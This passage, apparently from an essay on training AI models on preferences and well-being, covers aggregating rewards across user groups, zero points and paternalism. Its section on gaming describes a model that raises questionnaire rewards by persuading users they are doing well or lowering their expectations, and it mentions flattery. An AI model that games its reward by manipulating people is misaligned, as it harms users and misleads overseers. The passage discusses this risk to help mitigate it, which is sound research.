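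Response times are even easier to collect, because a website can record them without asking anything extra. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but it may also mean that the responses were short or that the annotator hardly read them, so times are more informative when the same person judges similar texts.

All these methods recover the strength of whatever drives people's choices. If people are asked "Which answer do you prefer?", the methods recover latent utility. Asking "Which answer left you better off?" would bring the result closer to well-being, but only as people perceive it.

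### Combining the estimates

Zhong and colleagues turn such estimates into a policy. Each label in their data records which party, or group of users, it came from. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate linear reward for each party, assuming that all the rewards are built from a few shared components. This lets parties with little data benefit from what the others reveal.
2. Work out how uncertain each party's reward is.
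3. Choose the policy with the best total, Nash product or worst-off result, using cautious estimates from the low end of what the data allow.

In the three-response example, the method can identify B because it keeps the two groups' labels apart. The caution in step 3 protects against responses that look good only because few people have judged them, but it can also lead the policy to favour a response that the best estimates rate as worse for every party. Suppose the best estimates for every party are 0.7 for response a and 0.6 for response b. If the data on a are sparse, the low-end estimates might be 0.4 for a and 0.5 for b, so the policy would favour b.

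The Nash and worst-off rules also depend on each party's zero point, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Adding 10 to all of group 2's utilities would leave the comparisons unchanged but change the result under both rules from B to A. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, under weak conditions, an aggregation rule that gives the same order for every set of utilities fitting the comparisons must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant. This excludes both the Nash product and the worst-off rule. A developer who wants to use either must set a zero point for each party, which partly determines who counts as badly off.

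The estimates describe whole parties, so a policy can be better for every party on average and still worse for some of their members. They also leave out people who belong to no party but are affected by the answers. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given and assume that people report honestly, though they cite later work showing that methods like theirs can reward misreporting.

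### Paternalism, measurement and gaming

A reward based on well-being will sometimes favour an answer that users don't want, so critics could call it paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that nobody would have to use the well-being mode. Users could also choose whether the model simply does as they ask, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. The model would give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

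Making the mode optional answers much of the objection, but it also changes which people count as "everyone." People who sign up for a coach probably want some criticism, so their preferences should conflict with their well-being less often. However, the people flattery harms most may be the least likely to sign up.

Developers also have no agreed theory of well-being to build into a reward. Denton and colleagues stress that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and they don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. A cautious developer could require one answer to rank above another only if it was better for everyone on several measures at once, such as mood, life satisfaction and relationships. Hedonists and objective list theorists could both accept many of those rankings. But the rule would often not require either answer to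 rank higher, for example when flattery improves mood but lowers social satisfaction.

Some critics consider follow-up surveys too noisy and too intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and that companies should collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They point out that the usual alternative, training on engagement, also affects people's lives, but nobody audits it. This is a good argument for collecting the data but a weaker one for training on them, because people who volunteer and keep answering may differ from those who drop out.

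Gaming is a more serious problem for training. A model rewarded on questionnaire answers can get more reward by improving people's answers without improving their lives. It might persuade users that they are doing well, or lower their expectations. Hindsight simulation avoids this because the model can't influence the simulated outcome, but a real user fills in her questionnaire after weeks of talking to the model. Developers could check the answers against evidence that is harder for the model to influence, such as exam results or reports from friends. They could also keep some measures out of training and see whether those improve too.

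One compromise is to train on informed preferences by telling annotators the known effects of each answer before they choose. Hindsight feedback does this for purchases, and Anthropic's test of what a user would endorse on reflection is similar. This addresses false beliefs and leaves the final choice to people, so it is harder to criticize as paternalistic. But it satisfies a Pareto principle over well-being only to the extent that informed people choose what is good for them.
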